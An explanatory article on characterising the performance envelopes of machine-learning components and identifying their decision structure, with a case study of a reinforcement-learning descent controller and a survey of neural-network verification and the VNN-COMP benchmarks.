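# Performance envelopes and system identification for machine-learning components

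## What a performance envelope is, and what system identification means

A machine-learning component is a trained model, together with the steps that prepare its inputs and convert its outputs, used as one part of a larger engineered system. Examples include the pedestrian detector in a car and a neural network that steers an aircraft during descent. Engineers who build such a component into a system need to know under which conditions it performs well enough and what its outputs depend on. A component's performance envelope is the set of conditions in which it performs well enough. System identification means modelling an unknown system from its measured inputs and outputs. The idea of a performance envelope comes from aviation and system identification comes from control engineering, and both need some adjustment before they fit a trained model.

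### From the flight envelope to a trained component

An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of speed and altitude combinations at which it can fly safely. Engineers draw it as a closed region on a chart, because the range of safe speeds depends on altitude. For example, a speed that keeps an aircraft aloft at sea level may be too slow in the thin air at 12,000 m. During a flight-test programme, the term means only the part of the region that test pilots have already flown successfully, regardless of what the designers expect of the rest.

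The stricter sense suits machine learning better. Conventional software has a specification and a program that follows it, whereas a learning algorithm infers the behaviour of a model from data, as Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. There is usually no design calculation from which to read off the limits, so somebody has to go and find them. Written as a formula, the envelope is

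E(ε, τ) = { c : P(loss ≤ ε | c) ≥ τ }

Here c stands for an operating condition, which may be a single number such as visibility or a list of several (visibility, time of day, camera angle). The loss is a number that grows as an output gets worse. For a detector that is either right or wrong, it can be 0 or 1; for a component that estimates distance, it might be the error in metres. The tolerance ε is the largest loss that still counts as a success. The vertical bar means "given", so P(loss ≤ ε | c) is the probability of success when condition c holds, averaged over everything c leaves open, including the exact image, the sensor noise and any randomness inside the component. The threshold τ is the probability of success the engineer requires. A condition belongs to the envelope if the component's probability of success there is at least τ.

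To see what the formula adds to an ordinary test score, suppose a camera-based detector looks for runway lights during landing approaches, and its success rate depends on visibility as follows.

| Visibility | Success rate | Share of approaches | Contribution to average | In the envelope at τ = 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 m | 99.5% | 70% | 69.65 points | Yes |
| 500 to 1,000 m | 97% | 25% | 24.25 points | Yes |
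| Below 500 m | 80% | 5% | 4.00 points | No |
| All approaches | 97.9% | 100% | 97.90 points | |

The average of 97.9% exceeds a 95% requirement, but when visibility is below 500 m the detector misses the lights in one approach out of five. That band accounts for 5% of the approaches and nearly half of the misses. The envelope also depends on τ. At τ = 99% it shrinks to visibility above 1,000 m, and at τ = 80% it includes all three bands. A claim about a component's envelope is therefore incomplete unless it states ε and τ.

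The third column is the operational profile, the probability of each operating condition in actual use. It affects the average but not the envelope. If an airline moved the same detector to a foggier airport, where the shares were 30%, 30% and 40%, the average would drop to about 91%.

The success rates in this table have two limitations. Each is an average over a band, so 80% below 500 m is compatible with 95% at 450 m and a far lower rate at 100 m. The rates also have to be estimated from tests, and a random sample that follows the operational profile contains the fewest tests in the band where, in this example, performance is worst. Only about 50 of 1,000 sampled approaches would fall below 500 m, and 40 successes out of 50 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89% for the true rate.

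### Three regions that people confuse

The measured envelope is easy to mistake for two other regions, and the mistake matters because all three may have the same axes.

One of the two is the operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions a component is designed for, as its designers declare them in writing before anyone uses it. The term comes from the car industry, and standards for road vehicles and aviation now build on it. Kaakai and colleagues describe an ODD by its parameters, the permitted range of each and, where relevant, how often the values occur (the operational profile). The other region is the support of the training data, the set of inputs that the data's source can produce. Unlike the envelope, neither region describes how well the component performs.

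Kaakai and colleagues describe a notional flight envelope with three different boundaries, none of them based on a measured error rate. Designers assign the take-off phase to a machine-learning component and declare a domain of Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 ft. (Mach number is speed relative to the local speed of sound, and some airfields lie below sea level.) There are too few take-off records from below sea level to train on, so the designers restrict the model inside the component to altitudes of 0 ft and above. Once the aircraft is in service, heavy cargo versions take off at more than Mach 0.4, which extends the region in actual use to Mach 0.5.

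The runway-light detector could show every kind of mismatch. Suppose its declared domain is visibility above 300 m by day and night, but its training images all come from daylight. An approach at 400 m visibility in daytime fog is inside the declared domain and, if the images included fog, inside the training support, yet the detector could still fail too often there. A clear night is inside the declared domain but outside the support, and only testing can show how well the detector works there. The detector may also work well at 2,000 m visibility over a type of lighting that the declared domain leaves out.

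A subtler problem is that the description of the domain may lack a parameter it needs. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data points that satisfy every declared range but belong outside the domain for this reason. The envelope formula has the same weakness. If wet tarmac halves the detector's success rate and c contains no entry for wetness, P(loss ≤ ε | c) averages over wet and dry runways, so a condition can pass even though it would fail if only wet runways were counted.

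Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that people describe a domain in terms of fog, rain and road layout, while a neural network works on arrays of numbers, so the inputs that are hard for a person may differ from those that are hard for a network. For example, an image recogniser labelled a photograph of street art on a building as a bus. They argue that testing organised around the human description will create false confidence, and that effort would be better spent interrogating the model to discover the domain in which it works. This is a position paper with one example, so it doesn't show how large the gap usually is, and Ryan and McDermid admit that they are unsure how feasible the interrogation would be. The core of their argument doesn't depend on an experiment, though, because a declared domain records what designers intend, which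 is not evidence of performance.

### System identification

In control engineering, the unknown system is typically a physical process such as an engine or a chemical reactor. The engineer chooses inputs, applies them, records the outputs, fits a mathematical model to the records and then validates the model on fresh data. Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Control-Oriented System Identification*, state the aim as a model that explains the data behind it and also generalises to inputs it has not met. A common form for the model is

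x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)
y(k) = C x(k) + D u(k)

where u(k) is the input at time step k, y(k) the output, and x(k) an internal state that carries the past forward. Fitting means choosing the matrices A, B, C and D so that the model's outputs match the recorded ones.

Validation is important because many different models can usually explain the same records, and new data of the same kind may not distinguish between them. In *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations*, Cipresso (2026), who wants to bring system identification into psychology, sets a demanding standard. The model and the real system must stay within a stated tolerance of each other under every test input in a set not used for fitting. He adds that the standard is only as strong as that set. A model with the wrong structure can pass if the test inputs cover only a narrow region.

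Engineers classify models by how much they assume in advance. A white-box model comes from first principles, such as Newton's laws applied to a falling body. A grey-box model also takes its form from prior knowledge, but engineers estimate some of its quantities, such as a drag coefficient, from data. A black-box model assumes only a flexible family of functions, which engineers fit to data. Prior knowledge reduces the number of candidate models. Sivaranjani and colleagues favour building in known physical properties such as conservation of energy, partly for that reason and partly because the failures of an unconstrained neural network are hard to trace to a cause.

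The terms are used slightly differently for trained components. The component is often the controller rather than the process being controlled, and it is modelled so that it can be inspected. Its developer usually has every weight in the network, so it is a white box in the software testers' sense that its internals are open to view. Its decision structure, meaning which inputs the output depends on and by what rule, is still unknown because it can't be read from a list of millions of weights.

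### Identifiability, and why the inputs must vary

Identifiability concerns whether unlimited data of the available kind could single out one model of the system. Cipresso defines this formally. Let θ stand for a model's unknown quantities. A family of models is structurally identifiable over a set of permitted inputs if any two values θ₁ and θ₂ that produce the same distribution of outputs under every permitted input are equal. Practical identifiability concerns whether a finite, noisy set of records determines θ closely enough to be useful.

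Identifiability can fail when a system is recorded only at rest. Suppose a system has one state, which follows x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) and which an engineer can read directly. With the input held at 1, the state settles at b/(1 − a). This value is 2 both for a system with a = 0.5 and b = 1 and for one with a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, so even a year of recordings at rest would not distinguish them. If the input then switches to 0, the systems can be distinguished at the next step, when the first reads 1.0 and the second 1.6.

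Varied inputs solve that case, but not every case. If a signal passes through two amplifiers in series and the engineer can measure only what goes in and what comes out, the engineer can work out the product of the two gains but not each gain separately, whatever the input. The engineer then needs another sensor or a different model.

Control engineers have a precise test, called persistent excitation, for whether an input varies enough. For a single input signal, write the sequence as the first row of a matrix, the same sequence shifted by one step as the second row, and so on for k rows. The input is persistently exciting of order k if no row is a weighted sum of the others. A constant input gives identical rows, so it fails at order 2. Sivaranjani and colleagues explain that, for a linear system whose rules do not change over time, an engineer can use one long enough record with a sufficiently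 exciting input to check whether any shorter record could have come from the same system. This guarantee does not cover deep networks, because they are not linear, but identifying them still requires varied inputs.

Cipresso demonstrates the effect in simulation. He uses a linear system with random noise and known parameters to generate two sets of records, one with richly varying inputs and the other with nearly constant ones, and fits a model to each by standard methods. He then feeds new inputs to the true system and both models, and compares their output distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into another. The model fitted to rich inputs follows the true system closely, at a distance of 0.35. The model fitted to near-constant inputs is at a distance of 1.62, and its predicted trajectories degenerate.

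The demonstration is an easy test because the candidate models have the same linear form as the true system, so the right answer was always among them. Cipresso gives only one distance for each condition, and the demonstration involves no human behaviour, despite the paper's title. It does isolate the cause well, since only the variety of the inputs differs between conditions.

The same problem arises when testers evaluate a trained component on whatever data happen to exist. If all the foggy approaches in the runway-light records come from one airport, the failures fit "the detector fails in fog" and "the detector fails at that airport" equally well. More records from the same source will not help, so testers have to find or stage fog at another airport.

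### Where the pairing comes from

The proposal to treat the two tasks together comes from systems engineering, the discipline of specifying, integrating and testing complex systems over their whole life. Ali Raz of George Mason University and several co-authors developed it between 2021 and 2024. A 2021 conference paper by Raz, Blasch, Guariniello and Mian surveyed the challenges that AI-enabled aerospace systems pose for the discipline. Raz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI and Counterfactuals for Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Engineered Systems*, argued that established test methods are still necessary but no longer enough. Those methods rely on clear requirements and on parts whose behaviour engineers can observe and control, whereas a deep network learns from data and its decisions are opaque.

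They proposed adding two tools, explainable AI and counterfactual testing. Explainable AI is a family of techniques for making a model's decisions understandable to people. Counterfactual testing puts a component into hypothetical situations that its training may never have covered. Two months later, Raz (2023) gave a talk at a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop, *Test and Evaluation of AI Systems with Explainable AI and Counterfactuals*. He said on his closing slide that the tools help to characterise performance envelopes and perform system identification. His worked example was a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward.

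Raz, Blasch and Chang (2024) borrow a thought experiment that shows why the tasks belong together. A classifier that has learned from pictures in which military vehicles are typically green may well label a green school bus a military vehicle. The error shows both a condition in which the component fails (green buses), which concerns its envelope, and its reliance on colour, which concerns its decision structure. Either finding would lead an engineer to the other. The usual practice of training on about 80% of a data set and validating on the remaining 20% could miss both, since the held-out pictures have the same shortage of green buses.

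Raz goes too far in claiming that counterfactual testing, which his slides mark as work in progress, "provides the identifiability of the system". Unusual inputs can distinguish models that fit ordinary inputs equally well, as the switch from 1 to 0 did above. But they do not guarantee identifiability, which also depends on which models are under consideration and what the engineer can measure. No input can distinguish the two amplifiers, for example. A failure rate measured in fog, a proof over a range of inputs and a score for each input feature likewise rest on different assumptions, and an engineer who pools them can no longer tell which claim about the component the evidence supports.

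## Case study: a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning

The flight controller in Raz's workshop talk comes from *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI* (2022), in which Raz, Nolan and colleagues looked for both the envelope and the decision structure of the same network. They disturbed the controller's simulated flights, scored its inputs with SHAP (a method that divides a model's output into one contribution per input), and compared its descent with a mathematically optimal one. All three kinds of evidence concern the same task, so a reader can check them against each other, and they don't entirely agree.

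### The task and the training

An unpowered passenger vehicle is flying level at an altitude of 30 km and a speed of 3 km/s, roughly ten times the speed of sound, when an emergency forces it down. It has to reach 3 km, again in level flight, as quickly as possible. The controller steers only through the angle of attack α, the angle between the vehicle's body and the oncoming air. Write h for altitude, v for speed and γ for the flight-path angle, which is the direction of travel above or below the horizontal. Apart from the distance covered over the ground, the simulated vehicle obeys

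dh/dt = v sin γ
dv/dt = −D(α)/m − (μ/r²) sin γ
dγ/dt = L(α)/(m v) + (v/r − μ/(v r²)) cos γ

where D is drag, L is lift, m is the vehicle's mass, r its distance from the Earth's centre and μ a constant for the Earth's gravity. The command α appears only inside drag and lift. It bends the path and slows the vehicle, and only then does the altitude respond, so a correction needs time to take effect.

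The controller is a neural network with four inputs: time, altitude, velocity and flight-path angle. Once a second it outputs one of 11 angles of attack, evenly spaced from −20° to 20°. Raz and colleagues trained it on 500,000 simulated descents of up to 50 s each, using proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. They drew the starting conditions at random around the nominal values. Each second cost the controller a penalty equal to the fraction of the descent still to go, and a successful arrival after t seconds earned

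80(1 − t/50) + 20(1 − |γ|/5°)

Arriving one second sooner was therefore worth 1.6 points, and arriving one degree closer to level was worth 4. When Raz and colleagues checked the finished controller, they accepted any arrival at or below 3 km with a path within 5° of level.

### Varying the start of the descent

The first of the six robustness tests changed one starting condition at a time, by up to 40%. With changes of 30%, the vehicle still reached its target when the velocity or flight-path angle was changed, but it failed when it started from high altitudes.

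The second test varied all three conditions together using Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each variable's distribution into as many equally probable slices as there are samples and takes one value from each. With 50 samples, each 2% slice of the altitude distribution supplies exactly one starting altitude, whereas an ordinary random sample of 50 would leave about 18 slices empty. This even coverage applies only to each variable separately. Three variables with 50 slices each form 125,000 combinations, and 50 samples cover only 50 of them. All the samples are also chosen before the first run, while an adaptive search chooses each new test based on earlier results.

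Raz and colleagues sampled from a wider distribution than they had used in training, with standard deviations of 8 km, 0.8 km/s and 5.33°. They plotted the results as a heat map in which each cell shows the success rate over 50 missions. The table compares the largest variations with no failures to the spread of the training data.

| Starting condition | Nominal value | Standard deviation in training | Largest variation with 100% success |
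|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 30 km | 5 km | 5% (1.5 km) |
| Flight-path angle | 0° | 2.5° | 10% (probably 2°) |
| Velocity | 3 km/s | 0.5 km/s | 20% (0.6 km/s) |

For flight-path angle, 10% probably means 2°. The nominal angle is 0°, so 10% of it would be zero, and Raz and colleagues do not state another base. The sampling spreads suggest a base of 20°, because 8 km and 0.8 km/s are each 26.7% of their nominal values, and 5.33° is 26.7% of 20°.

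The altitude limit of 5%, or 1.5 km either side of the nominal 30 km, is surprisingly tight. If the starting altitudes in training had a standard deviation of 5 km, about three-quarters of the training descents began outside that limit. The controller still failed in some of those conditions even though training had covered them thoroughly, so its envelope is smaller than the training support. The failed flights that Raz and colleagues plot all started high, so a symmetrical limit may also understate how far below 30 km the controller would work.

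A 100% success rate over 50 missions is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem. A controller with success probability p completes 50 independent missions in a row with probability p⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.942, so a perfect cell supports a success rate of at least 94% at 95% one-sided confidence. This narrowly misses the 95% threshold used earlier for the runway-light detector. Meeting that threshold takes 59 successes without a failure, and meeting a 99% threshold takes 299. Larger samples were feasible because simulated descents take few resources. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, a later framework, makes statistical robustness bounds a standard part of such testing and demonstrates the process on autonomous drone landing.

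### Disturbing the commands and the readings

During flight, errors can enter through the command the vehicle carries out or the readings the network receives. Raz and colleagues tested both.

The third test replaced the network's command with a fixed one for 5 s. The vehicle recovered when the override came in the first 20 s but missed its target when the override came after 25 s. *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI* (Raz, Ezra and Williams, 2021), an earlier slide presentation of the work, places the unrecoverable window at 25 to 30 s. Timing matters because the undisturbed descent lasts only 35.5 s, at an average sink rate of about 760 m/s. Late in the flight, the network changes its command often to bring the vehicle level, and five seconds of the wrong command leave little height to correct the path.

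The fourth test added a random error to every command. With errors of up to 2°, the vehicle always reached its target. With errors of up to 4°, as large as the gap between neighbouring commands, Raz and colleagues observed a failure "after 1000 different runs" and concluded that the tolerance lies within ±4°. If they mean one failure in about 1,000 runs, the success rate at ±4° was near 99.9%. At that rate, a controller would complete 50 missions without a failure about 95% of the time. The limit on command errors would then follow a far stricter standard than the limits on starting conditions, and it would be misleading to plot the two on one chart as if they marked the same probability of success.

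The fifth test replaced the altitude reading with a constant false value for 10 s. In the first 20 s, this made no noticeable difference if the false value was less than twice the true one, but between 20 and 40 s it caused the mission to fail. The sixth test multiplied the reading by a random factor between 0.5 and 3 for 5 s at random moments. Raz and colleagues show one failed descent from this test but give no failure rate.

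### Why a high start did more harm than a false reading

Starting altitude had a larger effect on success than the other two starting conditions, yet corrupting the altitude reading had only a limited effect. Raz and colleagues were struck by this apparent contradiction.

They answer that the tests change different things. A false reading imitates a faulty sensor. The network receives the wrong altitude, but the vehicle's true altitude and the air around it don't change. When the fault ends, the network receives the true altitude again and can correct the path. Changing the starting altitude alters the flight itself, and later readings can't undo that. A vehicle that starts at 39 km instead of 30 km has 9 km farther to fall, and it begins in air about a quarter as dense, where a given angle of attack produces much less lift.

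This part of the explanation is convincing, and the timing results fit it. The paper also says that a false reading creates a mismatch between the observed altitude and the reward, which the simulation calculates from the true altitude. This point is weaker because the reward affects the network only during training. These tests use the finished network, so the mismatch cannot affect its commands.

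"Sensitivity to altitude" can thus refer to two properties. Changing the starting altitude tests the controller and the vehicle together, which an engineer needs to determine the mission envelope. Changing only the altimeter reading comes closer to isolating the network's own response, which is relevant to its decision structure. An engineer setting altimeter requirements should use the fifth and sixth tests, and one deciding the height from which the vehicle may begin an emergency descent should use the first two.

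### What the attribution found

To attribute the controller's commands to its inputs, Raz and colleagues collected about 39,000 data points from 1,000 descents. They used 999 descents as reference data for SHAP and explained the commands in the remaining one. SHAP ranked altitude as the most important input overall, followed by velocity, time and flight-path angle.

They then looked at three moments in that descent when the command jumped. The table gives their SHAP values before and after each jump, with an added column for the sum of each row, calculated from the unrounded values.

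| Data point | Command | Time | Altitude | Velocity | Flight-path angle | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | −8° | 0.34 | 1.28 | 3.67 | 0.28 | 5.58 |
| 30 | −10° | 0.16 | 1.87 | 3.45 | 0.10 | 5.58 |
| 33 | −10° | 0.16 | 3.35 | 1.92 | 0.15 | 5.58 |
| 34 | 0° | 0.15 | 3.84 | 1.42 | 0.17 | 5.58 |
| 41 | 0° | 0.13 | 5.21 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 5.58 |
| 42 | 20° | 0.11 | 5.37 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 5.58 |

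Velocity contributes more than altitude at the first jump, but altitude dominates at the other two. Raz and colleagues interpret this as the controller pulling out of the dive before it drops too far. Their interpretation makes physical sense, since altitude should matter more as the target approaches.

The six equal sums in the last column are a serious problem. SHAP values are additive, so a fixed baseline plus the contributions of all the inputs must equal the model's output. Equal sums therefore mean equal outputs, but the commands in the table range from −10° to 20°. Either the SHAP values explain some quantity other than the commands printed beside them, or the table contains an error. Raz showed the same numbers in a talk with William Miller in September 2022.

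The commands are also puzzling. Eleven evenly spaced angles from −20° to 20° lie 4° apart, so they include −8° but not −10°. The slides for the 2022 talk give steps of 2°, which would include −10° but make 21 commands. The network used in the attribution analysis may therefore differ from the one the paper describes. Until somebody repeats the analysis, the finding that velocity dominates at some points has little support, and the overall ranking also calls for caution because it rests on the same single descent.

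Raz and colleagues also take the attribution as an explanation of the robustness results, since altitude ranks first in both. But the two results match only loosely. SHAP measures how the network's output depends on the altitude it receives, so the natural check is to corrupt that input, and doing so had limited effect except late in the descent. The other two inputs rank in the opposite order. Flight-path angle is last in the attribution, yet the controller tolerated only 10% variation in it, compared with 20% for velocity. With three starting conditions to compare, agreement on first place alone could easily be chance.

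### Comparison with the optimal descent

The third part of the study used a problem that engineers can also solve conventionally. Raz and colleagues computed the fastest possible descent from the nominal start with an indirect method, which finds a path that meets the mathematical conditions any optimal path must satisfy. The optimal descent takes 27.1 s. It holds the angle of attack at −20° for more than half the flight, to dive as steeply as possible, and then raises it to 20° to level out. The learned controller begins more gently and takes 35.5 s, which is 31% longer.

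Raz and colleagues describe the learned descent as near optimal, and note that the optimal descent can vary its command continuously, while the network chooses from a list once a second. The list probably accounts for little of the gap, since it includes both −20° and 20°. The reward formula does not explain the slower flight either. Before the per-second penalties, the optimal descent would earn 56.6 points for its arrival, while a 35.5 s descent can earn at most 43.2. The training stopped short of the best available behaviour, perhaps because the network had to handle a wide range of starting conditions.

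The robustness tests counted any arrival as a success, so only this comparison revealed the shortfall. If the controller were required to descend within 25% of the optimal time, even the nominal start would lie outside the envelope.

All the evidence comes from simulation, and the training, the robustness tests and the optimal solution use the same aerodynamic model. If that model is wrong about lift at 3 km/s, all three share the error, and comparing them cannot reveal it. Raz and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of a test method and say that it may not transfer to every use of reinforcement learning in aerospace. A simulated vehicle is a reasonable choice for demonstrating a method, but it gives no grounds for trusting this controller in a real emergency.

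### The journal version and two studies from Delft

The work appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Aerospace and Electronic Systems* in 2024 as *Explainable AI and Robustness-Based Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning*. The article is framed more broadly. Its title no longer mentions the high-speed vehicle, and its references now extend to home energy management, wireless scheduling and radar.

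Two master's theses from Delft University of Technology extended the work on attribution for learned flight controllers. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning*, Van Zijl (2022) studied a controller that keeps adjusting its network during flight. He plotted each input's SHAP value against the input and measured the slope. In ordinary flight the points lay along straight lines, so the controller had learned a linear law, which multiplies each input by a constant and adds the results. Its neural networks could have represented far more complicated rules.

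A slope is more informative than a ranking because it describes how an input affects the command and can be used to predict it. Van Zijl built a linear controller from the slopes and flew it in simulation on the same mission as the original, starting at 2,000 m and 80 m/s, to compare the two flights directly. He also cut the effectiveness of the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, by 25% after 67 s and tracked how the slopes changed as the controller adapted. Raz and colleagues did not test their attribution in this way.

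The second thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same type of controller in harder conditions: near the stall, at large sideslip angles and at the limits of the control surfaces. The laws remained almost linear, but their slopes changed continuously. The thesis likens this to an extreme form of gain scheduling, the established practice of switching a controller's constants as flight conditions change. It also applied SHAP to a more complex controller that was trained in advance and had nonlinear laws.

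The Delft controllers, also in simulation, only had to follow a commanded pitch or roll rate. The descent controller has to dive for most of the flight and then pull up hard at the right moment, so the Delft controllers' near-linear laws are no reason to expect a near-linear law here.

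## Theory: what can be proved about a region, and what input-output data cannot identify

The flight controller's 50 flawless descents supported a success rate of only 94%, because a sample leaves most of a region untried. But a network's weights define an exact function, so a computer can sometimes prove, without sampling, that a property holds for every input in a region. Records of inputs and outputs are weaker evidence than the weights, because two components can agree on every record and still behave differently on other inputs.

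### Proving a property for every input in a box

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a required property of the output. It tries to prove that every input in the set gives an output with that property, or to find one that doesn't (a counterexample). The set is usually a box, meaning each input variable can take any value within its own range.

Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output

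y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Suppose the property to prove is y ≥ 0. The simplest method, interval propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

- x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], and ReLU leaves this range unchanged.
- x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], which ReLU turns into [0, 1].
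- y therefore lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0], or [−1, 2].

This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. For y to be −1, the first term would have to be 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, and the second term would have to be 1, which requires x₁ to be 1. Interval propagation allows this impossible combination because it doesn't account for the inputs the two terms share.

Smaller boxes tighten the bound, but no number of them would prove y ≥ 0 here. If x₁ is confined to a strip of width w, the same arithmetic gives y ≥ −w, so a hundred strips would prove y ≥ −0.01.

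A verifier can instead split on the sign of x₁ − x₂, which determines whether the second ReLU is active. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second term is 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0. If x₁ ≥ x₂, both ReLUs pass their inputs through and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is also at least 0. The two cases cover the whole box, so y is at least 0 throughout it. In the second case, the verifier must keep the formulas so that x₁ cancels, because intervals alone would still give a lower bound of −1.

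Splitting soon takes too much computation, because n undecided ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases. Practical verifiers therefore tighten the bounds first, by enclosing each undecided ReLU between straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Substituting this line for the second term gives y ≥ x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2. The right-hand side is at least −1/2, so the lower bound on y rises from −1 to −1/2 without any splitting. The verifier then splits only where the bounds are still too loose, and discards each case that the bounds settle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine these two steps and run on graphics processors.

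No known verifier is fast on every network. One of the competition's benchmarks translates logic problems, called 3-SAT formulas, into small ReLU networks so that each network has a counterexample exactly when its formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, and no known method does that.

### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

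The field's classic benchmark is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons in six layers. Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks in 2017. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 verification problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

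In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the stated property in 139 cases and found counterexamples to it in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted 8 teams and 16 main-track benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The competition grew to 11 teams, with 13 tools, and 24 main-track benchmarks in 2026. The table shows a selection from 2026. A tool settles a problem by finding either a proof or a valid counterexample within the time limit.

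| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Problems | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 84% |
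| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, or about 94%. This figure depends heavily on which problems people submitted, and nearly a third of them came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with only 4,000 parameters.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder because they contain more complicated operations. The transformer benchmark uses two image classifiers shrunk to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Each classifies only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

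Even the best tools can fail to settle problems about networks trained to make proofs easier. One benchmark uses six image classifiers of this kind, and α,β-CROWN settled 63% of its 60 problems. That rate is not typical, because the benchmark's designer picked the problems to cover a range of difficulty and included 18 that the same tool had previously failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

Results for the full test sets give a better idea of how much accuracy a classifier loses in exchange for such a guarantee. One classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5%, and the verifier could prove that it classified 66.0% of test images correctly even if each colour value changed by up to 2 of its 255 brightness steps. A classifier with the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a proven accuracy of 35.5%.

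A proof also depends on the program that produces it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. These counts may be too low, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and learn that a claimed proof is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

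Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds its results. Very close to a boundary, a property can therefore hold in exact arithmetic and fail in the rounded computation, or the reverse.

### A proof covers only what somebody wrote down

The proof that y ≥ 0 applies only to inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.5, the same network gives −1. The proof also doesn't show that y is the right answer, which depends on what the network is for. People choose both the input set and the property, and a verifier cannot detect a bad choice of either.

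A proof can place a whole region inside the envelope at τ = 100%, provided the proved property guarantees a small enough loss. For image networks, though, the region rarely corresponds to an operating condition. The usual region is a box around one test picture that lets every pixel become slightly brighter or darker. Fog doesn't fit in such a box, and a box wide enough to include foggy versions of the picture would also include pictures of almost anything else.

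Some benchmarks do use physical conditions. One covers camera movement in a room, but only over distances of around a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its designers attached a second network that generates the image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But a proof about it applies to a real taxiway only if real images resemble the generated ones.

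Controllers also act repeatedly, which a property of a single output does not capture. An ACAS Xu property concerns one piece of advice, but a collision depends on a series of them and on how both aircraft move. The emergency-descent controller has only four inputs, so a verifier could probably determine whether it ever commands a sharp pull-up above a given altitude. Proving that it reaches 3 km safely would be much harder, because the verifier would have to combine about 35 successive commands with the equations of flight. One competition benchmark includes the motion of a drone, but it approximates the equations of motion with a small neural network.

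### Different weights, same function

The split used to prove y ≥ 0 also shows how the small network's output depends on its inputs. Inside the box, y equals x₁ + x₂ when x₁ is the smaller input and 2x₂ when x₁ is the larger, so x₁ no longer affects y once it exceeds x₂. This analysis used the weights. An engineer who can only run the component has to infer its structure from outputs, and no set of outputs can completely determine the weights.

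One reason is that the order of the neurons in a layer makes no difference to the output. A layer of 50 neurons, as in ACAS Xu, has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders. Another is that a ReLU neuron can be rescaled. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes nothing. For example,

y = ½ ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂) − 3 ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/3)

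is the same function as before. The ambiguity resembles that of the two amplifiers in series. It is harmless to an engineer who wants to predict the component, because every version has the same envelope and depends on its inputs in the same way. It does mean that the size of a single weight has little meaning by itself.

The order of neurons and the scale of their weights and biases may be the only ambiguities. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that, under certain conditions, a network's outputs determine the number of layers, the number of neurons, and all the hidden layers' weights and biases, apart from order and scale. The conditions exclude some networks, such as those with a neuron that no input ever activates, because that neuron's incoming weights could have many different values without affecting the output.

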